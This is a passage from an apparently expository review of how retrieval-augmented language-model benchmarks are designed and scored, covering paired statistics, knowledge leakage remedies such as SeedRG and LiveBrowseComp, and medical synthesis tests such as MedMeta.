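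A confidence interval shows how large the gain might plausibly be, which McNemar's test doesn't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each question and calculating the standard error of the average difference. For the table above, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 26 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would give a standard error of 6.5 points, because the calculation would have to allow for one set happening to be easier.

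A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval and also works for ratios such as relative gain. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together. It calculates the gain for the new set and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

Both methods assume that the questions are independent. OKBench has five questions per article, and a model that misunderstands an article may get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For OKBench, a bootstrap should therefore resample whole articles instead of single questions.

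#### Comparing the gains of two models

Suppose that one model gains 6 points and another 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the first model gained more. The difference is just 2 points, and its own standard error could be about 3.5. To test it directly, calculate the following for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

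d = (r₁ − c₁) − (r₂ − c₂)

Here r and c are a model's results with and without documents, and the numbers identify the models. The average of d is the difference between the two gains. Its standard error can be calculated from the variation in d across questions, or with a bootstrap that keeps all four results for a question together.

To compare how well two models use documents, an evaluator has to test for differences in K and A, because a significant difference in gain doesn't mean that one model uses documents better. In the invented example, the gains of 17 and 39 points would differ significantly with enough questions, although K and A were identical.

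Comparing many models also produces false positives. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. The multiple-choice part of OKBench covers 26 models, which makes 325 pairs.

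### How a single closed-book run creates false losses

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. This matters a great deal for K and A. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and that documents make no difference to it. An evaluator runs the closed-book test once and labels the 700 questions that it gets right "known" and the other 300 "unknown". With documents, the model again gets about 70% of each group right:

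| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| "Known" (700) | 490 | 210 |
| "Unknown" (300) | 210 | 90 |

The documents neither removed 30% of the model's knowledge nor supplied 70% of what it didn't know, although the table makes it look that way. A second closed-book run would have produced the same table. The false losses and false acquisitions cancel out, so the total gain of zero is still correct, but the split between losses and acquisitions is wrong.

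The problem remains when questions vary in difficulty, as real ones do. If the model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, it would still appear to lose a third of its known answers even if the documents had no effect. Pandey (2026) sorted questions by a single closed-book run in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, so the closed-book score on "known" questions was 100% by construction.

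#### Evidence from coding agents

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured this error in tests of coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can consult. Most combinations of agent and task had three runs in each condition. Zhang and Long held back one run from each condition and used the others to pick the combinations in which the agent scored at least 80% without skills. On the runs used for picking, scores in these combinations appeared to be 16.1 points lower with skills than without. On the held-back runs, they were 0.5 points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

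Where the first runs had shown a loss, the loss averaged 56.2 points on those runs and 9.9 points on the held-back runs, with an interval that excluded zero. Some of the harm may therefore have been real, but much less than first appeared.

The same error can make a selective system look better than it is. Zhang and Long tested a rule that supplies skills only where the model fails without them. On the recorded runs, the rule seemed to add 2.9 points compared with always loading the skills. When they shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills", which removed any real effect, the rule seemed to add 4.5 points. On held-back runs it added 0.1. An agent with a 70% chance of success passes three runs in a row 34% of the time. When that happens, the rule withholds the skills and the agent is scored at 100%, although its true rate is still 70%.

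#### Estimating what a model knows

The remedy is to repeat the closed-book test. *When to Trust Context* (2025) collects 32 answers to each question and sorts the questions by the share that are correct: "highly known" (at least 85%), "maybe known" (30% to 85%), "weakly known" (above zero but below 30%) and "unknown" (none). Even with 32 answers, a question that the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly would still be labelled "unknown" about 19% of the time.

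More runs don't fully solve the problem, because questions near a boundary can still land in the wrong group by luck. A safer method is to sort the questions with one set of closed-book runs and measure the starting score with another. In the invented example, the "known" questions would score about 70% in the new closed-book runs and 70% with documents, so the false loss would disappear. Parmentier and Lamine (2015) similarly argue, in *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory*, that researchers who test students first need to see what gains and losses look like when nobody has learned anything.

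Always choosing the most likely token would make the runs agree but hide the model's uncertainty. A question the model gets right 55% of the time could become one it always gets right, and a small change to the prompt might then reverse the result. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) therefore varies the solved examples in the prompt and counts a fact as highly known only if the model gets it right with all of them.

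Repeated runs also make the estimate of the total gain more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results by question reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to 8. Averaging over many runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

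Averaging gives each question a fractional score, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error and the bootstrap still do. *DRBENCHER* (2026) takes a majority vote over three runs, so each result is still either right or wrong. But voting changes what the test measures, because a model that is right 70% of the time on a question will get the majority vote right 78% of the time.

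### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, both C and R include lucky guesses. An evaluator can apply the standard correction for guessing to each score before calculating the gain. On the four-option version of OKBench, the accuracy of blind guessing, c, is 25%:

| Model | C, raw | C, corrected | R, raw | R, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 8.1% | 59.1% | 45.4% |
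| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 38.7% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

The correction increases the gain in points by a third, from 28.0 to 37.3 for the small model and from 42.2 to 56.3 for the large one. The relative gain increases much more, from 90% to 457% for the small model and from 78% to 146% for the large one. The small model's increase is larger because the correction removes most of its closed-book score.

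The share of errors removed stays at 40.6% and 91.8%, because the correction divides both R − C and 1 − C by 1 − c, which cancels. This is a practical advantage for multiple-choice tests, although the correction still counts some informed guesses as knowledge.

The correction also applies only to total scores and can't identify which answers were guesses, so K and A remain distorted. A model that guessed blindly in both conditions would appear to lose 75% of its known answers and acquire 25% of its unknown ones. Repeating the runs with the options in a different order can expose many of these guesses.

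### Counting refusals

A right-or-wrong score treats "I don't know" as an error. Documents can then improve a model's behaviour without much effect on R. Consider an invented case with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| With documents | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Retrieval raises accuracy over all questions by 10 points. But accuracy on attempted questions rises from 44% to 83%, and wrong answers fall by 40. If each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the total would rise from −10 to 40. Reporting how many questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, both with and without retrieval, lets readers apply whatever penalty suits their use.

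*CLADE* reports results in this way for its questions about drugs and diseases. Its smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, declined fewer than 4% of the questions without a document and between 8% and 21% with one, depending on what the document contained. The prompt can also cause such a shift, so both prompts should allow the model to decline on the same terms. If only the retrieval prompt includes an instruction to decline when the documents lack the answer, the model may decline questions it would otherwise answer correctly, which would lower K.

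Some evaluators give a model credit for declining to answer when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, told models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On Natural Questions, Gemma 7B gave this reply to 52.4% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, and Llama 2 7B to 2.8%. But Gemma also gave it to 28.6% of the questions whose documents contained the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2. Much of Gemma's apparent advantage may therefore come from declining more often in general.

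## How can a benchmark keep memory out of the retrieval-augmented score?

A model with documents in its prompt may still answer from memory. A benchmark has knowledge leakage when a model can answer its questions without the retrieval they were meant to require. Leakage raises the retrieval-augmented score. It also makes good and bad retrievers look alike, because every system built on the same model benefits from the same memory.

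The formula from the previous section, R = C × K + (1 − C) × A, shows how this happens. Suppose that one retriever lets a model acquire 80% of the answers it doesn't know and another only 40%, and that the model keeps its known answers equally well with both. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

R₁ − R₂ = (1 − C) × (A₁ − A₂)

The retrievers differ by 40 points if the model knows none of the answers, but by only 10 if it knows 75% of them. Such high closed-book scores are common on older benchmarks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, found that without documents, GPT-5 answered 75% of a sample from QASC, a set of school science questions, and 50% of a sample from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles.

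The problem gets worse as a benchmark ages, because later models may have seen the questions during training or may know more about the world. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of multi-step questions designed to be unanswerable without the text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26 F1 on it with no documents.

A closed-book score shows how many questions a model can answer from memory, but not how many it still answers from memory when given documents. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 100 HotpotQA questions. It answered 67% correctly from memory and 86% with retrieval. In 34 cases it was right even though the retriever had missed some of the linked evidence. The answer still appeared somewhere in the retrieved text in 26 of these cases, so only the other eight answers clearly came from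 memory.

Evaluators have tried four remedies: removing questions that models already know, replacing names or facts, asking about recent events, and withholding the evidence to see what a model can still answer.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

The simplest remedy is to ask a model each question without documents and drop the questions it answers correctly. The difficulty is deciding which model to use for this filtering.

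For *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) built 3,266 four-option questions about wine from facts with stored sources. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models judged that about 83% of a 50-question sample could be answered without the source. In human review, the share was about 12%, and the two sets of judgements agreed no better than chance. Khudov concludes that the models greatly overestimate how many questions can be answered from memory.

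The test results suggest otherwise. Khudov's evaluation appears to have given models only the questions and options, and OpenAI's o3 answered 83.6% correctly. The panel's estimate was therefore about right for a strong model, although o3's score includes some lucky guesses. The human figure describes what people know about wine, and it is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so it must reflect a stricter standard than picking the right option.

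A filter should use the models that the benchmark will test. If it uses only one of them, that model is at a disadvantage, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the search part of FACTS, and questions that other models can answer from memory stay in the benchmark. Dropping every question that any tested model can answer from memory is fairer, but it leaves fewer questions and has to be repeated for each new model.

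Khudov kept the 1,601 questions that the panel flagged and reported them separately. Across 16 model configurations, accuracy was 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. Yet o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 70% of the rest correctly, or about 60% after the standard correction for guessing, so the filter missed many questions whose answers these two models knew.

#### The wording of the filter

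The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini an empty context and told it to use nothing else, it answered none of the HotpotQA questions correctly. When they asked it to use its own knowledge, it scored 67%. A filter based on the first prompt would have removed none of the questions.

Even the second prompt let the model reply "I don't know", so a test without documents can miss questions it could have guessed. On 50 questions that compare companies' financial filings, GPT-5-mini scored 6% without documents. With retrieval, it gave 17 correct answers despite incomplete evidence, and in five of those cases the retrieved text didn't mention the correct company. The questions listed the candidate companies, so the model could pick one. A filter that requires an answer to every question would catch more questions that the model can guess.

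#### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering also changes the mix of questions, because those that no model can answer include the hardest ones and those with a wrong or ambiguous listed answer. Khudov examined the 97 questions that all 16 configurations had missed and removed 54 as defective, for example because the marked answer was wrong or every option was correct. Khudov also dropped nine doubtful questions, leaving 34. An evaluator who filters strictly therefore needs to check the surviving questions by hand.

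### Replacing the names: SeedRG

Instead of dropping a question that models know, an evaluator can change it into one they don't. Liu and colleagues do this with SeedRG, a program that starts from an existing question, its answer and its supporting documents:

1. A language model extracts the people, places and other entities, and the relations between them, as a graph. The graph records which facts a reader must connect to reach the answer.
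2. The model proposes a new name for each entity, of the same type but unlikely to be known. A composer becomes another composer and a city another city.
3. The program makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the documents.
4. It extracts the graph again and discards the new version if the structure has changed.
5. It asks the new question three times without documents. If any reply contains the answer, it rejects the question and tries other names.

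For example, one original question asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, and the answer is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer is Galician-Welsh.

The replacement step matters because telling a model to write questions that require documents is not enough. When Liu and colleagues tried this, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could still answer 18% to 53% of the new questions from memory. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

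Liu and colleagues judge a benchmark by its leakage error and its answerability accuracy. Leakage error is the closed-book score, C, and should be low. Answerability accuracy is the gold-document score minus the closed-book score, G − C, and should be high. On HotpotQA, replacing the names reduced GPT-5's leakage error from 0.500 to 0.014 and raised its answerability accuracy from 0.338 to 0.418, so the new questions look better on both measures.

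Adding the two measures gives the gold-document score. For GPT-5 this is 0.500 + 0.338 = 0.838 on the original questions, but 0.014 + 0.418 = 0.432 on the new ones. With the right documents in its prompt, the model now fails more than half of the questions. All three models did worse (scores in %):

| Model | Original, no documents | Original, gold documents | New names, no documents | New names, gold documents |
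|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 1.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 93.2 | 13.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 81.1 | 4.1 | 51.4 |

The remaining leakage may reflect the choice of filter. Liu and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4o-mini, so the last step probably tested that model's memory and not Claude's. Three attempts also miss many questions that a model can sometimes answer from memory. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that all three attempts fail and the question passes the filter.

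#### Why does the gold-document score fall?

Part of the fall is intended, because some of GPT-5's original 83.8% came from memory and the new questions remove that help. But a rough calculation suggests that the loss of memory doesn't explain the whole fall. On the new questions, GPT-5 acquired about 42% of the answers it didn't know. If it had done the same on the original questions and kept every answer it already knew, it would have scored 50 + 0.42 × 50 = 71%. Its actual score was about 13 points higher, so the original documents seem to have been easier for it to use. Partial knowledge may have helped, since a model that remembers one of two required facts has to find only the other.

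The replacements may also have damaged some questions. A program can change a person's full name but miss a nickname, or leave a detail that no longer fits. Claude answered 54 of the 74 questions correctly, which limits how common this can be. GPT-5 answered only 32 correctly, so Claude got at least 22 of the 42 questions that GPT-5 missed. Damage that makes a question unanswerable can't explain those misses, although it could explain many of Claude's 20.

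GPT-5 may also have declined to answer more often. The published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, but another experiment with replaced names suggests that models can respond this way. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) gave models five documents and told them to decline if the evidence was insufficient and to report any conflict. When one document contained the answer, OLMo 3.1 32B treated the question as answerable only 41% of the time, averaged over four prompts. The paper reports that larger models trained to follow instructions often decline even when they have the evidence.

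Liu and colleagues regard the difficulty as unchanged because the graphs kept their structure, with the average number of nodes and connections within 5% of the original. The gold-document scores suggest that matching the graphs is not enough to keep the difficulty the same. Their second measure can't reveal this problem, because it rises whenever C falls faster than G, so an evaluator should also report the gold-document score.

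#### Do retrievers look more different?

Liu and colleagues also tested four retrieval systems. With GPT-5 on the original HotpotQA questions, the best and worst systems were 2.7 points apart, or two questions out of 74. With new names, the gap widened to 17.6 points, as the formula predicts when C falls.

On WikiHop, another multi-step set, the gap between the best and worst system instead shrank from 18.6 points to 10.0 with GPT-5, and it shrank with the other two models too. One possible reason is that the models now answered fewer questions correctly even with the gold documents. A better retriever adds little if the model can't use the documents it retrieves. These gaps are also imprecise, because ten points on WikiHop is only seven questions.

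### Parallel worlds: SynthWorlds

Unfamiliar names don't necessarily make documents harder to use. Gu and colleagues built two versions of the same small world from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database, one with the real names and the other with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each version has about 6,300 documents and the same 1,200 multi-step questions.

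The difference between a model's scores in the two worlds is what Gu and colleagues call the knowledge advantage gap. These are GPT-5-mini's F1 scores:

| Condition | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Gold documents plus distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

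With the right documents in the prompt, GPT-5-mini and the three other models in the published results did slightly better on invented names than on real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real entities can distract a model from the text. Their method may also have favored the invented names, because they wrote each document with those names first and then put the real names back, so any awkwardness from the conversion would affect the real version. SeedRG converts in the opposite direction, which makes it less likely that new names alone caused GPT-5's poor results there, although the models and questions were different.

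The second row shows that memory can add more to a retrieval-augmented score than the closed-book score suggests. Scores were 21.4 points higher for the real world than for the invented one without documents, and 25.4 points higher after one search. Part of the increase arose because familiar names helped the search as well as the answer. The retriever, which used GPT-5-mini to index the documents, found 56% of the linked documents in the real world but only 45% in the invented one.

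Subtracting the closed-book score removes only some of the effect of memory. One search raised the model's score by similar amounts in the real world (28.2 points) and the invented one (24.2). But the gold documents raised it by 66.5 points in the real world and 89.9 in the invented one, because the answers the model already knew left less room for improvement.

Running every test twice lets a benchmark measure the effect of memory, which a single set of altered questions can't do. But a language model writes all the documents from database entries, so they lack much of the clutter and inconsistency of real sources. The method also removes only facts about named things, so a model can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that universities train doctors.

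### Changing the facts but keeping the names

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real names and changes only the fact that answers the question. A language model writes a document with a placeholder for the answer, and a program fills the placeholder with different values of the same type. For example, one question asks when Mozart performed the Turkish March, and the date in the document can differ from run to run. The main experiments used three values for each question and averaged the results, so a model that ignored the document and repeated one remembered date could be right for at most one of the three.

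The Qwen2.5 models that Tan and colleagues examined answered about 30% of questions correctly with some values but not with others. A test with a single value per question would have recorded each of these questions as either right or wrong. Random variation between runs could explain some of the inconsistency, and some values may have been less plausible than others.

This method keeps the real entities and most of the true facts around them, but the document now contradicts a true value that the model may have memorized. If it has, the score depends partly on whether the model answers from the document despite the conflict. Using invented people avoids this problem because the model has no stored facts about them.

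Changing facts also requires checking. Tan and colleagues first gave several models the correct facts with no distractors. Multiple models failed on about 30% of the questions. People then reviewed and corrected those questions, looking for values that contradicted the rest of the document or didn't fit the listed answer.

### Asking about recent facts: LiveBrowseComp

A benchmark can also keep memory out of the score by asking about events after a model's training, which requires no invented names. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies this idea to search agents, models that run searches and open web pages over many steps. It is a response to leakage in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

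That figure measures what models can guess when told to answer, because the closed-book prompt asked for their best guess if they were uncertain and they had four attempts at each question. Chen and colleagues used a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and evaluated each question once, and GPT-5-mini answered none of 100 BrowseComp questions. The models also differ, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the prompts.

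The new benchmark has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before it was built. The researchers collected events from six sources that cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They removed widely reported events, which models can learn about soon after they happen, and answers that might change, such as box-office totals. In one example, the solver must name an art film from clues about its themes and the two companies that made it. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

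Other people then checked every question. They looked for older sources that could replace the recent ones and dropped a question if they found substitutes for all of its recent sources. They also dropped a question if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

All the tested models scored below 2% without tools. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% across four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but individual models' scores fell by 14 to 36 points, with nine of the 11 falling by 27 to 36.

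#### Does lost memory explain the drop?

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of useful memory, because human searchers did about equally well on both sets, solving 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones in similar amounts of time. But the new questions could still be harder for the models, because a recent and obscure fact may appear on only one or two pages, which the models' search tool might not cover as well as older material. The models could also have scored higher on BrowseComp by finding copies of its answers on the web, which is a separate problem from memory.

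The results don't clearly show that memory was the main cause of the drop in scores. If it were, the models that knew most should have lost most. On a subset of BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had about twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.0 (44.5% and 21.3%), but MiniMax M2.5 lost 32.4 points on the new benchmark and GLM 5.0 lost 30.5. Being able to guess an answer in one of four attempts may be a poor measure of how much memory helps during a search.

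The ranking also changed moderately. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp, almost 17 points behind GLM 5.1, but came sixth on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, where 1 means the same order, so BrowseComp scores are still a fair guide to the new ranking. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart was higher, at 0.87.

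The main drawback of recent questions is that they expire. A model trained a few months later may know the answers, so people have to write and check a new set. This is expensive when each check takes three people and a fourth to review their work. OKBench's automated daily news questions cost far less, but they cover well-known stories that models can partly guess.

### Removing the evidence

The remaining remedy is to keep the questions and remove the documents that answer them. If a search agent still gets a question right, the answer must have come from memory or a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* describes this experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents labeled to show which ones support each answer. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, so the agents could search as usual but couldn't find evidence for the right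 answer.

Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly, counting a question as correct if one of four attempts succeeded. With the blocked search, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and fell furthest, to 8.0%, while Kimi K2.6 lost more than 23 points and answered almost nothing. A in the earlier formula should be close to zero when there is no evidence, so the agents kept only about a quarter of the answers they could give without searching.

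The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. When the evidence was available, the key information in more than half of the agents' queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document. When an agent retrieved supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

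This behaviour fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a person solving a puzzle also tries ideas that no document suggested. And the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% has at least two other plausible causes.

#### Reluctance to answer without support

The prompt without tools instructed models to commit to their best guess, while the usual search prompt instructed them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt may withhold a correct guess because it found nothing to support it, which counts as a failure in the experiment.

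Instructions can have an effect this large. In Chen and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, they accounted for the difference between 0% and 67%. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 3.1 32B declined 97% of the time when the documents lacked the answer. Counting the best of four attempts increases the contrast, because it favors a model that makes four different guesses over one that declines four times.

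#### Misleading documents

The blocked collection still contained documents that resemble the question but support a wrong answer or none. These documents could lead an agent away from a correct guess even if it was willing to answer from memory. The researchers mention this possibility but treat it as part of the same weakness.

Chen and colleagues found signs of both problems when GPT-5-mini searched the live web for answers to BrowseComp questions. Its instructions were to use only the search results and to commit to an answer. In 33 of its 63 failures, it declined to answer because it had found nothing that met all the conditions. In the other 30, it named the wrong person, place or work, usually one that matched some of the clues, and cited at least one page in support. The experiment didn't block the evidence, so the proportions may differ in tests that do.

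Two changes to the blocked search would help separate the explanations. The researchers could tell the agents to give their best guess even if they find no support, as in the closed-book test. If the score then returned to about 26%, reluctance to guess would explain most of the drop. The researchers could also remove the misleading documents and leave only irrelevant ones. If the score stayed low after both changes, there would be much stronger evidence that the agents depend on confirmation.

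## How is synthesis from several documents tested?

A model can answer the harmonica question by finding one sentence and copying a name from it. It is harder to answer a doctor who asks whether a treatment works. Ten trials may have conflicting results, some may be small or badly run, and the overall answer may not appear in any of them. The model has to weigh the trials and write its own conclusion.

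A question can come with several documents and still be answerable from just one. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions from reviews by Cochrane, which assesses the evidence on medical treatments. Each question comes with the studies behind the review's finding. The researchers also had a model answer from one study at a time and recorded how often its answer matched the review's. One question compares a heart procedure with drugs for preventing strokes. The review found no difference, and the model gave the same answer from each of the three studies alone, so copying the finding of any one study would have been enough.

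The 24 models tested were more accurate when more of the individual studies agreed with the review, and also when the review's authors considered the evidence strong. The best model scored 62.4% overall, and all 24 relied too heavily on weak studies.

### What counts as a good synthesis?

Suppose a model receives three reports on a migraine drug. Report A describes a trial of 40 patients in which the drug halved the number of attacks. Reports B and C describe trials of 900 and 1,100 patients in which it worked no better than a placebo. A good answer is correct (the drug probably doesn't prevent attacks) and complete (it mentions both the promising small trial and the larger ones that outweigh it). The reports also support every claim in it, and each citation leads to a report that supports the claim it follows.

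An answer can meet some of these criteria and fail others:

| Sentence in the answer | True? | Supported by the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Two large trials found no benefit. | Yes | Yes |
| The drug can cause drowsiness. | Yes | No, none of them mentions side effects |
| The largest trial ended in 2019. | No, it ended in 2018 | Yes, report C contains a misprint |

An answer can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true and supported. An answer that mentions only that the drug halved attacks in a trial of 40 patients is accurate and easy to cite, but it leaves out the most important evidence.

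Tests differ in which criteria they score. The grounding part of FACTS, for instance, checks whether the supplied document supports the answer, so it would reject the sentence about drowsiness and accept the wrong date.

### MedMeta

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of the same question, usually with statistics. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tests whether models can write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which draw on 2,250 primary studies in 24 medical specialties. Three judge models compare each generated conclusion with the published one on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means the two are equivalent, a 3 means the main finding is right but details are missing, a 2 means the generated conclusion misrepresents the main finding, and a 0 means it contradicts the published conclusion.

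Each model works under six conditions:

- Title only: the model sees the title of the meta-analysis and writes the most likely conclusion.
- Step by step: the model splits the topic into questions, answers them from memory and drafts a conclusion. It tries again with new questions if an evaluation finds the draft inadequate.
- Five retrieved: a search system fetches five abstracts for each question.
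- Ten retrieved: the system fetches ten.
- Gold: the model receives the abstracts of all the primary studies, typically about 11.
- Negated: the model receives the same abstracts with their findings reversed.

These are the average scores of four of the seven models:

| Model | Title only | Step by step | Five retrieved | Ten retrieved | Gold | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
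| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Retrieved abstracts were nearly as useful as the gold ones, and slightly more useful for o4-mini. But the search was easier than a real one. Of the 25,000 abstracts in the collection, 2,250 were gold and the rest were a random selection from medical research, so few of the others could have been mistaken for relevant studies.

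People who write meta-analyses must reject many studies that are on the right topic but compare the wrong treatments or patients. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes such near misses in a collection of 140,585 articles for 422 meta-analyses. It scores the search, the selection of studies and the written conclusion separately. In its experiments, finding more of the right studies in the first search did not guarantee a better selection.

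#### How the closed-book prompt changes the gain

MedMeta has two closed-book conditions, and they give different pictures of how much the gold abstracts help:

| Model | Gain over title only | Gain over step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.02 | 0.45 |

How much the evidence seems to help each model depends on the baseline. Gemini, Gemma and Qwen all gain about one point over their title-only scores, but when the gain is measured from the step-by-step score, Gemma gains three times as much as Gemini. Both comparisons use the same gold scores. The results differ because working step by step from memory raised Gemini's score by 0.80 points and Gemma's by only 0.17.

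Some of that improvement may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from reasoning. In the title-only condition, Ha and colleagues ask the model for a concise conclusion. In the final prompt of the step-by-step condition, they also ask for effect sizes, specific comparisons and important limitations, all of which the judges look for. They use the same final prompt when the model has documents, so a gain over the title-only score reflects both the abstracts and the more detailed instructions.

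This makes the step-by-step score the better baseline, especially for the two retrieved conditions, which also split the topic into questions. A third closed-book run, given only the title but using the fuller instructions, would show how much of the improvement came from the wording.

The choice also affects whether there is a clear gain. Ha and colleagues report that documents significantly improve on the step-by-step scores across models, but they ran paired tests only on Gemma and MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. The gains for these two models (0.81 and 0.54 points) were significant. The gain of 0.09 points for o4-mini is small compared with the 95% intervals of its two scores, which extend about 0.2 points in each direction.

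MedGemma's extra training helped most when the model had no documents. MedGemma led Gemma by 0.40 points in the closed-book, step-by-step condition and by 0.14 when both models had the gold abstracts. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book test would have overestimated how much the training helps a user who can supply the studies.

#### When the documents are false

For the negated condition, a language model rewrote the abstracts to report the opposite findings while keeping their methods the same. All seven models then scored between 0.98 and 1.19, well below their scores with no evidence. Ha and colleagues conclude that current models fail to recognize and reject false evidence.

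The experiment gave the models little opportunity to detect or correct the false findings. The prompt required them to base the conclusion strictly on the supplied text and add no outside knowledge, so correcting an error would have violated the instructions. The false findings were also meant to be medically plausible, and the title-only scores, at 2.10 or below, suggest that the models often lacked the knowledge to reach the right conclusion. The results show that models follow false documents when told to rely on them, but not what the same models would do if the prompt allowed them to object.

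A conclusion based on the negated abstracts follows its sources but is false. In MedMeta, such a conclusion fails because the judges compare it with the published one. Tan and colleagues, who changed single facts in documents, gave credit instead for following the altered text. Either choice can be reasonable, but evaluators have to state which behavior they reward and ask for it in the prompt. If they reward truth, they should invite the model to point out evidence that looks wrong. They could also score each answer twice, once against the supplied documents and once against the published conclusion.

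The negated condition also shows why MedMeta needs judges. On BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, Gemini's conclusions scored 0.855 when it was given the gold abstracts and 0.845 when it was given the negated ones. The scores are close because a conclusion that a drug works uses nearly the same words as a conclusion that it doesn't work.

#### How reliable are the scores?

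Ha and colleagues chose their 81 meta-analyses from 1,463 candidates. For each candidate, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the abstracts and the published conclusion and rated, from 0 to 5, whether a reader could reach that conclusion from the abstracts. The researchers kept only the 187 with an average rating above 4 and sampled the 81 from these.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the models in the test, so the filter may have favored conclusions like those it tends to produce. Ha and colleagues answer that the results hold across model families, which is a good reason to trust the general pattern but doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini. The filter probably also removed many cases in which the abstracts conflict or omit something important, which demand the most judgement. Even so, Gemini scored only 3.16 with the gold abstracts on meta-analyses it had rated as feasible.

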